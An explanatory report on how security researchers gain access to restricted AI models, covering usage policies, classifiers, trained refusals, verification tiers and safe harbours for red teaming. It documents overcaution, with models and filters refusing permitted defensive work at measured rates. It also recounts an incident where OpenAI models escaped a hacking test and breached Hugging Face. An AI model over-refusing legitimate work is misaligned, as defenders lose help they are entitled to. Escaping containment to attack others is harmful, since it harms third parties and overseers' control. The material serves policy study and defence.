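# Policy exceptions and verification systems for giving security researchers access to restricted AI models

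## Restricted models and the two routes to using them

The strongest AI models can find flaws in software and write code that exploits them, which helps both defenders and attackers. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore block many security requests by default and offer approved users a less restricted service. Security researchers who are blocked can seek access in two ways. They can try to persuade a company or government to write an exception into its rules, or they can go through a system that checks their identity and whether the target's owner has agreed to the test.

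Access to restricted models is useful to defenders. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos models to organisations that secure critical software. *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that these organisations found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems between April and July 2026. The count comes from Anthropic, which thinks it is too low because it covers only some of the partners.

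A bug bounty hunter is a freelance researcher who looks for flaws in companies' products, under rules those companies publish, and earns a fee for each valid report. Suppose one suspects that the upload form on a shop's website lets an outsider run commands on the server. The shop invites tests of the site but pays only for flaws that a researcher can demonstrate, so she asks Claude to help her write a short exploit that runs one harmless command. A filter stops the request. Anthropic's help page for its access scheme, the *Cyber Verification Program*, gives exploit validation as an example of work that Claude may block, and it lists bug bounty hunters among the people who can apply to have the blocks eased.

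A policy exception would help a bug bounty hunter by changing the rules. Anthropic could declare that tests within a published bug bounty count as permitted use, and promise not to close accounts over them. Every hunter would benefit as soon as the policy was published, without filling in an application. But changing the policy would not change the filters that block requests, so Anthropic would also have to loosen them, either for everyone or manually for her account.

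Verification would change the settings on her account. She would prove her identity and describe her work, and might then receive the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers, with a target wait of two days. That tier covers validating vulnerabilities but not developing exploits, which requires the next tier. Only organisations can apply for the next tier, so her approval might no longer cover her work once a quick proof becomes a working attack.

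### Rules, filters and trained refusals

A usage policy is the set of rules a company attaches to its models, which it can enforce by blocking requests, closing accounts or going to court. According to KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026), Anthropic's current policy, in force since 12 November 2026, still allows users to do security research on systems they own or operate, and a block does not in itself mean that the user broke a rule. Earlier on-screen messages did not always make this distinction. In April, the company's coding tool rejected a question about settings in git, the program developers use to track changes to code, with an error message that called the request an apparent violation of the usage policy. The affected user reproduced the message in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026).

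Much of the blocking happens outside the model, in separate programs called system-level safeguards that screen requests and answers. These are usually classifiers, which are trained to sort text into categories. Van de Meer (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, reported that in September a classifier labelled work "cyber" in the middle of a coding session, cut off the answer from Claude Opus 5.5 and passed the job to the weaker Opus 4.8. The classifiers take in everything the model reads, including stored memory, files and web search results, so a user can set one off without having typed anything about hacking.

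In July 2026, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* divided the activity that Anthropic's filters blocked into two categories. "Prohibited use" covered activity with almost no legitimate purpose, such as writing ransomware or exfiltrating data in bulk, and it stayed blocked even for approved users. "High risk dual use" covered activity that defenders also need, such as exploiting a vulnerability or building offensive tools. Anthropic blocked this by default but would lift the block for people whose defensive purpose it had accepted.

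Anthropic ran Opus 5.5 on ten challenges that call for multistage cyber operations, with five attempts at each challenge under the filter settings for different users. Without special access, the filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. On the lowest tier they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. On the middle tier they blocked none, and the model completed 34, Help Net Security reported. The model was the same throughout, so the difference between zero and 34 completions comes from the filter settings. The benchmark consists of attack operations, which the filters exist to stop, so the figures are weak evidence of how often the filters would block someone patching a web shop.

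Trained refusals are part of the model itself, so removing external monitors does not remove them. OpenAI trained its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to decline clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and added automated monitors as a second layer, according to its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Anthropic warns approved users that they may still meet refusals from the model as well as blocks from the classifiers. Because a company cannot switch off trained refusals for individual accounts, it may build a second version of the model instead. OpenAI did this in April with GPT-5.4-Cyber, which is more permissive about cybersecurity requests, after some of its security partners complained that earlier models sometimes refused legitimate questions. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reported that only users on the highest tier would get it.

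Honest and dishonest requests often look the same because security work is dual-use. A working exploit proves to a program's owner that a vulnerability is real, but an attacker can use it to break in. OpenAI's example was the request "find vulnerabilities in my code." The person asking may want to repair the program or break into it, and the wording doesn't show which, or whether the code is theirs.

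Filters and models have to judge a request by its vocabulary, which is a poor guide to whether the sender is an attacker or a defender. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, examined 2,390 exchanges from a college competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request came from a defender. Refusal was 2.72 times as likely when the request contained words such as "payload", "shell" or "bypass", even when students had explained that they were defending. Students under time pressure may phrase things more bluntly than professionals do, so the ratio may not carry over to other users. Developers have good reason not to give such explanations much weight, though, because an attacker could easily type the same thing.

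In June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release of its most capable cyber models, and that making them both strong and precise was a major challenge. By October it was selling public models whose safeguards "block most cyber work", according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), and it promised to reduce false alarms.

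### Who asks for access

People who want more access to a restricted model than the public gets fall into three groups. Defenders use the model to find and fix flaws in other software. Independent testers study the model itself, using prompts to try to get around its safeguards or looking for ways it misbehaves, and publish what they find. Official evaluators run similar tests with a government's backing. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, uses slightly different groups (governments, third-party evaluators and defenders) and criticises AI companies for setting the terms for each ad hoc.

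Official evaluators can usually negotiate with a company directly, and some have legal powers. The European Union's AI Office, for example, may demand documentation from the makers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Individual researchers have no such standing, and the debate over exceptions and verification is mostly about those who work as defenders or independent testers.

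A defender needs extra capability, so a promise from Anthropic not to sue does nothing for the bug hunter whose exploit was blocked. A tester often needs no extra capability, because they are testing the public model with its safeguards on. But someone who spends a week getting a model to give forbidden answers leaves a record that looks like a week of rule-breaking, and the company may close the account or threaten legal action. A safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue or suspend researchers who act in good faith and follow set rules, can help with this.

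The two groups overlap somewhat. A person can belong to both, for instance by checking a company's product for security holes when the product contains a chatbot. RUSI found that evaluators will need deeper access as models grow more sophisticated if they are to help developers find weaknesses such as jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Still, a scheme designed for defenders may not help testers at all, because an account with relaxed filters is the wrong tool for checking whether the public filters work.

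### The case for each route

On the policy route, researchers ask whoever wrote the rules to change them. They may seek a safe harbour for testers, a clause that permits work on one's own systems, or a change in government policy. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter in June 2026 against a federal restriction on two Anthropic models.

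The advantages of an exception are speed and low cost. A company can draft one in days, and it covers everyone who meets its terms, so no staff are needed to review applications. It also requires no surveillance. Security work produces a list of unfixed vulnerabilities in someone's product, and researchers working under an exception don't have to let the AI company store that list. They also don't have to prove their identity, so those who work under pseudonyms, as some bug hunters do, can rely on the exception too.

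Much of the anger at verification comes from people who feel they should not need it. In November a senior product engineer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to look for easy security improvements in the engineer's own project. It found a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) says that seeking an exemption from the safeguards means waiting several business days, providing a government ID, losing any exemption from data retention, and possibly being rejected, all for permission to protect one's own service. KIberblick points out that the blog post doesn't name the Claude model and describes one person's experience. The complaint is awkward for Anthropic because in October the company had said its public models could look for vulnerabilities in source code the customer owns.

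The same story is also the best argument against relying on exceptions alone. The engineer's work already fell under an exception in the usage policy, but the filter blocked it because a request doesn't show who owns the project. An attacker can also read the policy and claim to own the code.

If the text of a request cannot show who is asking, the company has to verify the user some other way. It can then relax the filters for that account and keep them in place for the public. Verification can also work for large numbers of people. In April about 40 organisations had access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview by invitation, while OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams to its trusted-access programme once they had passed its checks. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity,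 Axios reported. Invitations favour people the company already knows, while published criteria and an application form give strangers the same chance, at least in principle. Under Anthropic's application scheme, a rejected applicant can try again after seven days.

The programmes have opened up more slowly than this argument would lead one to expect. OpenAI kept its most permissive models invite-only in February, and in April it limited the first release of GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted vendors, organisations and researchers. RUSI raises the harder questions of who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what someone who is refused access can do about it. A company that runs its own checks decides all of this itself.

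Researchers can also avoid both routes by switching to another model. The engineer finished the security review with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model running on European servers, so the block lost Anthropic some work and made nobody safer. Defenders of verification have to argue that attackers lose something by being kept off the strongest closed models, since otherwise the checks fall mainly on honest users. Supporters of exceptions have to explain how a company could honour a broad permission without giving the same access to people who lie about their purpose. Companies have so far combined the two routes. Approved users at Anthropic and OpenAI remain bound by the ordinary usage policy, and approval in effect gives them an exception that requires an identity check.

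### From the 2024 letter to the tiers of late 2026

In March 2024 a group of AI researchers published an open letter asking AI companies for a safe harbour. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber pilot. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and started two programmes, Project Glasswing for Mythos and the first Cyber Verification Program for its other models (CNA, *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*). On 14 April OpenAI added new tiers and GPT-5.4-Cyber. On 12 June the US government issued an export control directive against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic merged its two programmes into one with three tiers on 6 October, and its new usage policy took effect on 12 November. On 15 December stricter login requirements will apply to the lowest tier.

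## How safeguards block legitimate security work

Suppose a company hires a penetration tester to attack its systems and find their weak points. She suspects that an outsider can skip the login check on the company's customer portal, and she asks an AI model to write a script that would prove it. Her contract makes the work lawful, but the AI developer's usage policy may prohibit the request, filters around the model may block it, or the model may refuse it because of its training.

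### The policy text

The written policy is probably the least likely of the three to stop her. Anthropic continued to support finding vulnerabilities with permission when it revised its usage policy in September 2025, according to C# Corner's *Usage Policy Update*. Only the company can change the policy, and a new clause would help the tester if the company had threatened to close her account or sue her. It wouldn't help if a filter blocked a request that the policy already allows.

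A company that wants to write a more precise rule has little agreement to build on. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) began as an attempt to measure how skilled models are at attacks and how reliably they refuse harmful requests. The researchers decided they could not properly measure reliability because the field has no consensus on what models should refuse or how. They proposed a red, yellow and green scheme as a starting point, and named four settings in which a model should always refuse to help with an attack: government, healthcare, the power grid and transport. Under that rule, a model would refuse to help even a tester whom the hospital had hired. Anthropic instead allows authorised tests of the most critical systems, but only in its highest access tier.

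### The filters

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public on 9 June 2026, shares an underlying model with the restricted Mythos 5 but has much stronger filters. Anthropic later published a list of what those filters should and should not catch. It classed penetration testing and login bypasses as "high-risk dual use" and said it expected to block such work on Fable 5 until it could better limit access to people it knew to be acting in good faith. So when the filters block a penetration tester's request, they are working as intended.

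Anthropic classed scanning public systems, and finding flaws that other tools can already find, as low-risk dual use. It expected to allow many of these requests but still blocked a large share. It considered debugging, patching, log analysis, incident response and taking malware apart benign, so any block on these tasks was likely to be a false positive.

Many of the false positives are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" in which the filters also block requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. The margin also limits the damage from a weak jailbreak, since a user who gets slightly past the filter reaches only the harmless requests inside the margin. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and said it knew the extra blocks would frustrate users.

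Anthropic can change what this layer blocks for everyone, by moving the threshold, or for one customer, by relaxing the filters on an account. Verification can be enough to allow dual-use work, but the approval covers only one organisation's account, so a tester who signs in to her personal workspace still faces the usual blocks. Verification also doesn't loosen Fable's filters, because the programme covers only Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

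Government pressure can also move the threshold. The June export controls followed a report in which Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic found in its tests that several weaker public models could do the same, but it still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding.

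### The model's own refusals

A model may still decline a tester's requests after the company removes the filters from the tester's account. OpenAI measured how much this matters when it reorganised Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders, in August 2026. The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, gives approved users the general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level safeguards. The higher tier, Daybreak Red, gives them models trained for security work.

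OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test called the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate. The test measured how often each model responded to requests involving advanced work, such as bypassing logins, gaining higher privileges on a machine and chaining exploits.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with public safeguards | 1.5% |
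| GPT-5.6 Sol under Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber under Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber under Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters moved the figure by only half a percentage point because Sol declined about 98% of requests by itself, leaving the filters almost nothing to block. OpenAI did not publish the number of prompts, so even the half point may be noise. The large gains came from training GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built on Sol, to refuse less.

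One published example is a request for a macOS tool that bypasses the prompts protecting Keychain, the system's password store, and decrypts the cookies saved by Chrome. Sol declined with and without the filters, and so did GPT-5.5-Cyber. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber answered. The request doesn't mention an owner, contract or test, so the models might respond differently to a tester who explained her job.

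The rates measure how often the models answer, not whether the answers work. The permissive model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, is not better at everything: it did worse than Sol on OpenAI's test of finding vulnerabilities and writing them up, which the company attributed to the model's shorter reports. Sol under Daybreak Blue also did better in the standard setting of ExploitBench, where an agent must turn a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a full exploit. Sol could not have done that if it refused all exploit work, so its refusals must depend heavily on the wording and setting of the request.

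OpenAI recommends the Daybreak Blue tier for ordinary defence, such as code review, malware analysis, incident response and checking that a patch works. The test left this work out, so 2.0% is not the success rate of a typical Daybreak Blue user, and OpenAI gave no completion rate for this work. If the outside filters cause most of the blocks there, removing them could help a great deal.

The test did, however, cover requests like the tester's login bypass. Neither a clause in the usage policy nor an identity check that led only to Daybreak Blue would change Sol's training. She needs approval for Daybreak Red, and OpenAI must have built a suitable model. Before August, approval would have given her access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, which still refused more than two in five requests. Anthropic's models may refuse less, since Opus 5.5 completed most of its cyber challenges once the filters were relaxed.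 But the two companies used different tasks, and a long exercise against a practice target may provoke fewer refusals than a direct question.

### Refusals of purely defensive requests

The college-competition study, *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), gives a better idea of how models treat ordinary defence. Models refused 12.2% of the student defenders' requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 6.6%. The researchers detected refusals by matching phrases in the answers and counted vague, generic advice as a refusal, so some of the students counted as refused did get a reply.

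The refusal rate depended heavily on the task. Models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, which means closing off weak points before an attacker finds them. They refused 34.3% of requests about malware, 18.9% about incident response, and none about log analysis. The tasks with the highest refusal rates were mostly those that require a defender to discuss what attackers do.

Models refused 21.8% of the requests in which students claimed permission with a phrase such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), compared with 11.6% of the rest. Students might have made such claims more often when asking for something risky, so the researchers removed the claims and gave the models the same tasks again. The refusal rate fell to 13.7%. The researchers suspect that models have learned to associate these claims with jailbreak attempts, in which attackers often pose as security researchers.

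In the study, models refused 50.0% of requests that contained both attack vocabulary and a claim of permission, against 28.7% of requests with attack vocabulary alone. The 50.0% figure calls for caution because only about ten requests contained both, judging from the published percentages. The overall finding about permission rests on a larger group of perhaps 140 requests.

Campbell and colleagues also tested whether the models refused requests just because they contained certain words. They trained one program to predict refusals from the presence of attack terms and claims of permission, and another to predict them from a numerical representation of the whole request's meaning. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the first scored 0.572 and the second 0.827. The models were therefore responding to how closely a request resembled a harmful one overall. Avoiding words like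 "payload" would help a defender only up to a point, because defensive requests are similar in subject to harmful ones.

All three models date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. But telling a model that the work is authorized will probably remain a poor way to get past a refusal, because attackers can make the same claim.

### Fable 5's first weeks

Fable 5's filters drew complaints as soon as the model came out. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team, wrote on X that Fable rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post, according to SC Media. Anthropic said it was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and that some legitimate security work would go to the weaker Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). In its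 launch announcement, Anthropic called the safeguards "still stricter than would be ideal".

Rob T. Lee, then head of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that Fable passed his routine incident response and forensic tasks to Opus 4.8. Anthropic later listed incident response among the benign uses its filters were not intended to block. The company had said that such handovers happen in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure covers everyone who uses the model, and most of them never ask about security, so a filter could stop nearly every request from a forensic analyst and still affect very few sessions.

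The safeguards also blocked ordinary programming work. In July, it-daily described developer reports that Fable would not look for unused lines of code without first switching to Opus. Words such as "hook" and "unsafe" in a project could set off the filters, and Rust programmers can hardly avoid "unsafe" because it is a keyword in the language. These individual reports don't show how often this happens, but they are consistent with Anthropic's statement that its new classifier would flag more routine coding.

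Anthropic later relaxed the filters for everyone with Fable 5.1, and said the new cybersecurity safeguards wrongly blocked 60% fewer requests than before. Kelly reported in a blog post for the AI software company Waxell that the new version may look for vulnerabilities but may not develop exploits for them, and that it still redirects some dual-use security work. Programmers and code reviewers got this improvement without having to prove who they were. The penetration tester gained little, because the script she wants is an exploit.

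### Complaints from exploit researchers

Professional exploit developers also complain that approval doesn't reliably end the refusals. Chris Thompson, head of the security company RemoteThreat, said in July that answers were inconsistent and limits seemed to change from day to day, even inside the programmes for approved users. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* reports his view that this drives serious researchers to models they can download, such as the Chinese GLM family. An unnamed researcher at a smartphone component maker said that outside Anthropic's programme the tools become almost useless once they detect security work.

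Security researchers need to build exploits because a suspected flaw may be unreachable in practice or depend on a rare configuration, according to Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security consultancy NCC Group. They use a controlled attack to see how serious the flaw is, and later to check that the fix works. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) also includes the Anley interview, along with industry complaints that the same request can get a full answer, a partial answer or a refusal on different days, even after verification. Neither article measures how often this happens.

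Some exploit researchers would not use a hosted model for their most sensitive work even if it answered everything and identity checks were quicker. Paolo Stagno is the technical chief of Crowdfense, a company that buys unpublished exploits. He called the approval programmes infantilising, but his team also keeps vulnerability research on local models for fear that a secret flaw will leak to the cloud or end up in training data, Begeek reported.

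### The Hugging Face lockout

In July 2026 the filters hindered defenders during a real attack. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, found that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure, but did not know who was responsible. The intruders were OpenAI models that had escaped from an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that it was running the test without its usual filters.

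The company had to work out quickly what the intruder had done. It had recorded more than 17,000 attacker actions, which a later reconstruction, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), dated to between 9 and 13 July. Responders first sent the logs to leading models through commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained large volumes of real attack commands and exploit code. The students in the competition study had met no refusals on log analysis, but filters evidently treat logs full of live attack code differently.

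Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, so neither the attack data nor the credentials in it left the company. Analysis agents built on the model reconstructed the timeline, identified the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says this took hours instead of the usual days. The model also deciphered most of the code the intruder had encrypted.

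Hugging Face blamed the providers' guardrails for blocking the responders, but it did not name the providers, and "guardrails" covers both filters and trained refusals, so it is hard to tell which layer was responsible. If Claude Fable 5 was among the models, the block was a mistake by Anthropic's own standard, which lists log analysis and incident response as benign. Written policy was probably not the obstacle at any provider. If a filter was responsible, a verified account might have solved the problem.

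Hugging Face did not mention having applied to any trusted-access programme. It said it was passing its experience on to the providers but reported no replies from them. On 21 July, eight days after the last recorded attacker action, OpenAI announced that it had brought the company into its own programme. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* also places the company's admission after the incident.

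Applying for access during the attack would have helped Hugging Face little. In July, Anthropic aimed to decide on applications within two business days, while Hugging Face finished its log analysis in hours. Anthropic's programme also required customers to let it retain their data, so Hugging Face would have had to hand over logs that referred to its stolen credentials. Verification can help in an emergency only if a company has completed it beforehand and is willing to share such data.

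Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident, but added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, went further, arguing that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without difficulty. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission", though he has an interest in that argument because his business is built on open models. The incident is evidence against Sacks's position, because the attack came from models whose safeguards OpenAI had turned down, and OpenAI later concluded that its production filters would have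 detected the activity as unsafe.

The security profession mostly took the episode as a warning about relying on a provider. The SANS Institute pointed out that almost all defenders are outside any trusted-access programme. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the breach, told security chiefs in a SANS article, "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." In August Cisco's threat research group, Talos, advised organisations to record how often their models refuse security work and to plan around the results.

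## Exceptions granted by AI companies

AI companies make exceptions for security researchers in three main ways. They publish safe harbours that cover anyone who follows the rules, they invite chosen organisations to use a restricted model, and they loosen a model or filter when users complain. Safe harbours mostly help testers, while the other two mostly help defenders.

### The 2024 proposal for a safe harbour

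The best-known proposal for a safe harbour, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), came from people who test AI models. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults. The paper compared the policies of seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Every company except Cohere prohibited jailbreaks or similar tests in its terms of service and could close a tester's account or sue.

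"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports that, to its authors' knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public interest research. It keeps most of these cases anonymous, so outsiders can't check them. In one public case, an artist found that Midjourney's image generator had what he and a co-author called a "visual plagiarism problem", and Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without giving a reason. The company gave no refunds, so such suspensions soon cost hundreds of dollars.

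The threat of suspension also changed what researchers chose to study. Some waited for others to go first, picked milder attacks, or shared findings only with close contacts. Many worked on Meta's Llama models, which they could download and run without an account that could be suspended. Longpre and colleagues learned this from informal conversations with people who did the research anyway, so their evidence excludes anyone the rules deterred entirely.

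Some companies, including Anthropic and Meta, already offered a safe harbour, but only for research into ordinary security flaws such as unauthorised access to accounts. It did not cover someone who got a chatbot to write malware. Under the proposal, companies would make two promises to protect research into any behaviour that their usage policies forbid.

A company that offers a legal safe harbour promises not to sue researchers who follow its published rules. Researchers must test only the systems the rules cover, stop if they find other people's data, report flaws promptly and keep the details private for an agreed period, usually 90 days. In return, the company treats the work as authorised under computer-crime and copyright law and waives any conflicting terms of service. Researchers don't need approval beforehand, because the protection depends on conduct that a court can examine later.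 The promise covers only the company's own civil claims, so a prosecutor could still bring charges.

Under a technical safe harbour, a company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith researchers and would restore any account it had suspended by mistake. Without it, a company could promise not to sue a researcher and still end the research by banning them. Neither promise would oblige the company to switch off a filter or train a model to refuse less.

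The technical promise is the part of the proposal that requires vetting researchers. Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that the hard part is telling legitimate researchers from malicious users, and that someone may have to review exemptions in advance. They suggested giving this job to universities, government bodies or non-profits, perhaps through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme that shares computing resources with researchers. Each organisation would have its own access keys, approve its own researchers and be responsible for any misuse that the company traced to those keys. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data.

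If a company would not share that decision, the paper proposed that it publish its criteria, answer applicants by a deadline, explain refusals and review suspensions on appeal. The best-known request for an exception therefore already included a check on who the researcher was, two years before OpenAI and Anthropic opened their cyber programmes. The paper's main objection was to companies doing the checking alone. Sharing the decision has weaknesses too. The paper noted that a company might accept only a few partners, and an independent researcher would presumably have to find an organisation willing to vouch for them.

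### What companies changed after the letter

More than 350 people signed an open letter released with the paper. According to a launch post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by adding "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" to its safe harbour. It was still unclear, according to the post, which tests this covered. Cohere allowed stress testing and adversarial attacks as long as testers disclosed their findings properly, but made no explicit legal promise.

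Three months later, some of the same researchers took their case to the US government. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argued that companies discouraged safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who exposed flaws. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) urged policymakers to make a safe harbour a top priority.

A wider survey, *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, September 2025), found that 36% of 264 companies selling AI products had no public way to report a flaw. Only 48 companies mentioned AI in their disclosure policies. Two-thirds of those policies contained some form of safe harbour, compared with 18% of the policies that didn't mention AI. But a safe harbour helps a tester only if it covers the test, and only three of the eleven policies that mentioned jailbreaks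 accepted reports of them.

Piao and colleagues also used archived web pages to track changes. Seven companies changed their AI rules in 2023, at least twenty in 2024, and more than fifteen in the first eight months of 2025. Most of the changes concerned which products and flaws researchers could report. The letter may have contributed to the increase in 2024, but the trend had started the year before, and the study did not examine its causes.

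Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, covers flaws in the company's websites and applications and excludes red teaming and adversarial testing of its models. Anthropic invites people to report jailbreaks by email, but the policy's safe harbour doesn't clearly protect the testing that finds them. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against researchers who, "in our sole determination", made a good-faith effort to follow the policy. Longpre and colleagues had objected to that kind of clause at Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic softens it by saying it will generally presume good faith if researchers follow a list of rules. The policy doesn't promise that researchers will keep their accounts.

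A company has some reason to reserve the final decision, since an extortionist can also claim good faith. But a clause like this leaves researchers unsure, before they start, whether the promise will cover them, and it leaves the decision to a company that their findings may embarrass.

On 30 June 2026, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, where researchers can report cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) noted in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Researchers can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and can report the same jailbreak to other companies. The programme pays nothing, and neither of Anthropic's two announcements of it mentions protection for testers' accounts.

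Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who work in AI safety research and have reported jailbreaks themselves, found that Anthropic and OpenAI were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies run bounties for jailbreaks that yield help with chemical or biological weapons, and researchers must apply and sign an NDA to take part. Anthropic's NDA covers even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed. It is unclear under either NDA whether a researcher may warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

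| Company | Outside testing of its models | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Added model vulnerability research and academic safety research to its safe harbour in 2024 | Scope unclear in 2024; biology bounty requires acceptance and an NDA |
| Anthropic | Excludes adversarial testing from its disclosure policy; accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 separately | Anthropic alone judges good faith under the policy; the Fable 5 programme requires no NDA |
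| Google | Excludes jailbreaks from its vulnerability programme | Users can flag a bad answer inside the product |
| Meta | Excludes jailbreaks from its vulnerability programme | In 2024 Meta alone judged good faith |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Excludes model issues from its bounty | Researchers can write to a safety address |
| Cohere | Allowed stress testing and adversarial attacks in 2024 | Testers must disclose properly; no explicit legal promise |

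Google excludes jailbreaks on the grounds that they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to fix completely. That reasoning makes sense for a jailbreak that makes a chatbot rude, but less so for one that produces a working exploit, because the harm then falls on the target's owner. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also disputed that fixes must take long, since some methods can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

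An email address does not adequately replace a reporting programme. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper wrote to SpaceXAI's safety address about a jailbreak that worked on many harmful subjects. He attached redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply.

He and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to receive such reports, grade them and alert every affected company. The clearinghouse would also check the identities of the people submitting reports, so this proposal, like the 2024 one, depends on someone vetting the testers.

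### HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research

If every company writes its own terms, a researcher has to interpret each set separately. HackerOne tried to solve this with a standard text, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, launched on 20 January 2026. It offers this to customers alongside its 2022 Gold Standard Safe Harbor, which covers conventional software (HackerOne, 2026). An organisation that adopts the AI version promises to treat good-faith research on its AI systems as authorised and not to take legal action over it. It also grants limited exemptions from its terms of service and supports the researcher if a third party brings a claim.

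HackerOne's guidance on judging good faith differs sharply from Anthropic's clause. It tells organisations not to decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith. The two sides should try to agree, and if they can't, they should look to established best practice. An organisation also can't withdraw the protection because of a later disagreement, unless there is clear evidence of bad faith. HackerOne lists the 2024 memo by Klyman and colleagues among the recommendations its text follows, which is good evidence that the campaign influenced it.

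Adopters of the AI version are much harder to identify. HackerOne did not name any at the launch. Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, but that doesn't mean it has adopted this text. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that participating companies can display a banner on their profiles. It adds that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of their own research programmes, and that neither responded to a request for comment. OpenAI selects members of its red-team network by application, and some work as little as five to ten hours a year.

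Adoption of the older Gold Standard safe harbour gives a rough idea of how quickly the AI version might spread. The *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) from pwnkit, an automated hacking tool, counted 590 programmes visible to the project's researcher account, of which 171 (29%) had adopted the Gold Standard about four years after its launch. HackerOne now turns on the Gold Standard by default for new programmes, but organisations have to choose the AI version, so it may well spread more slowly.

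Adopting the AI safe harbour doesn't change which systems a programme allows people to test, so a company could adopt it and still leave its chatbot out of scope. The safe harbour also covers only systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. If a shop adopts it and runs a customer-service chatbot on Claude, a tester who jailbreaks the chatbot has the shop's permission, but the shop can't waive Anthropic's usage policy. Anthropic could object to the test, and the shop's own account might be at risk.

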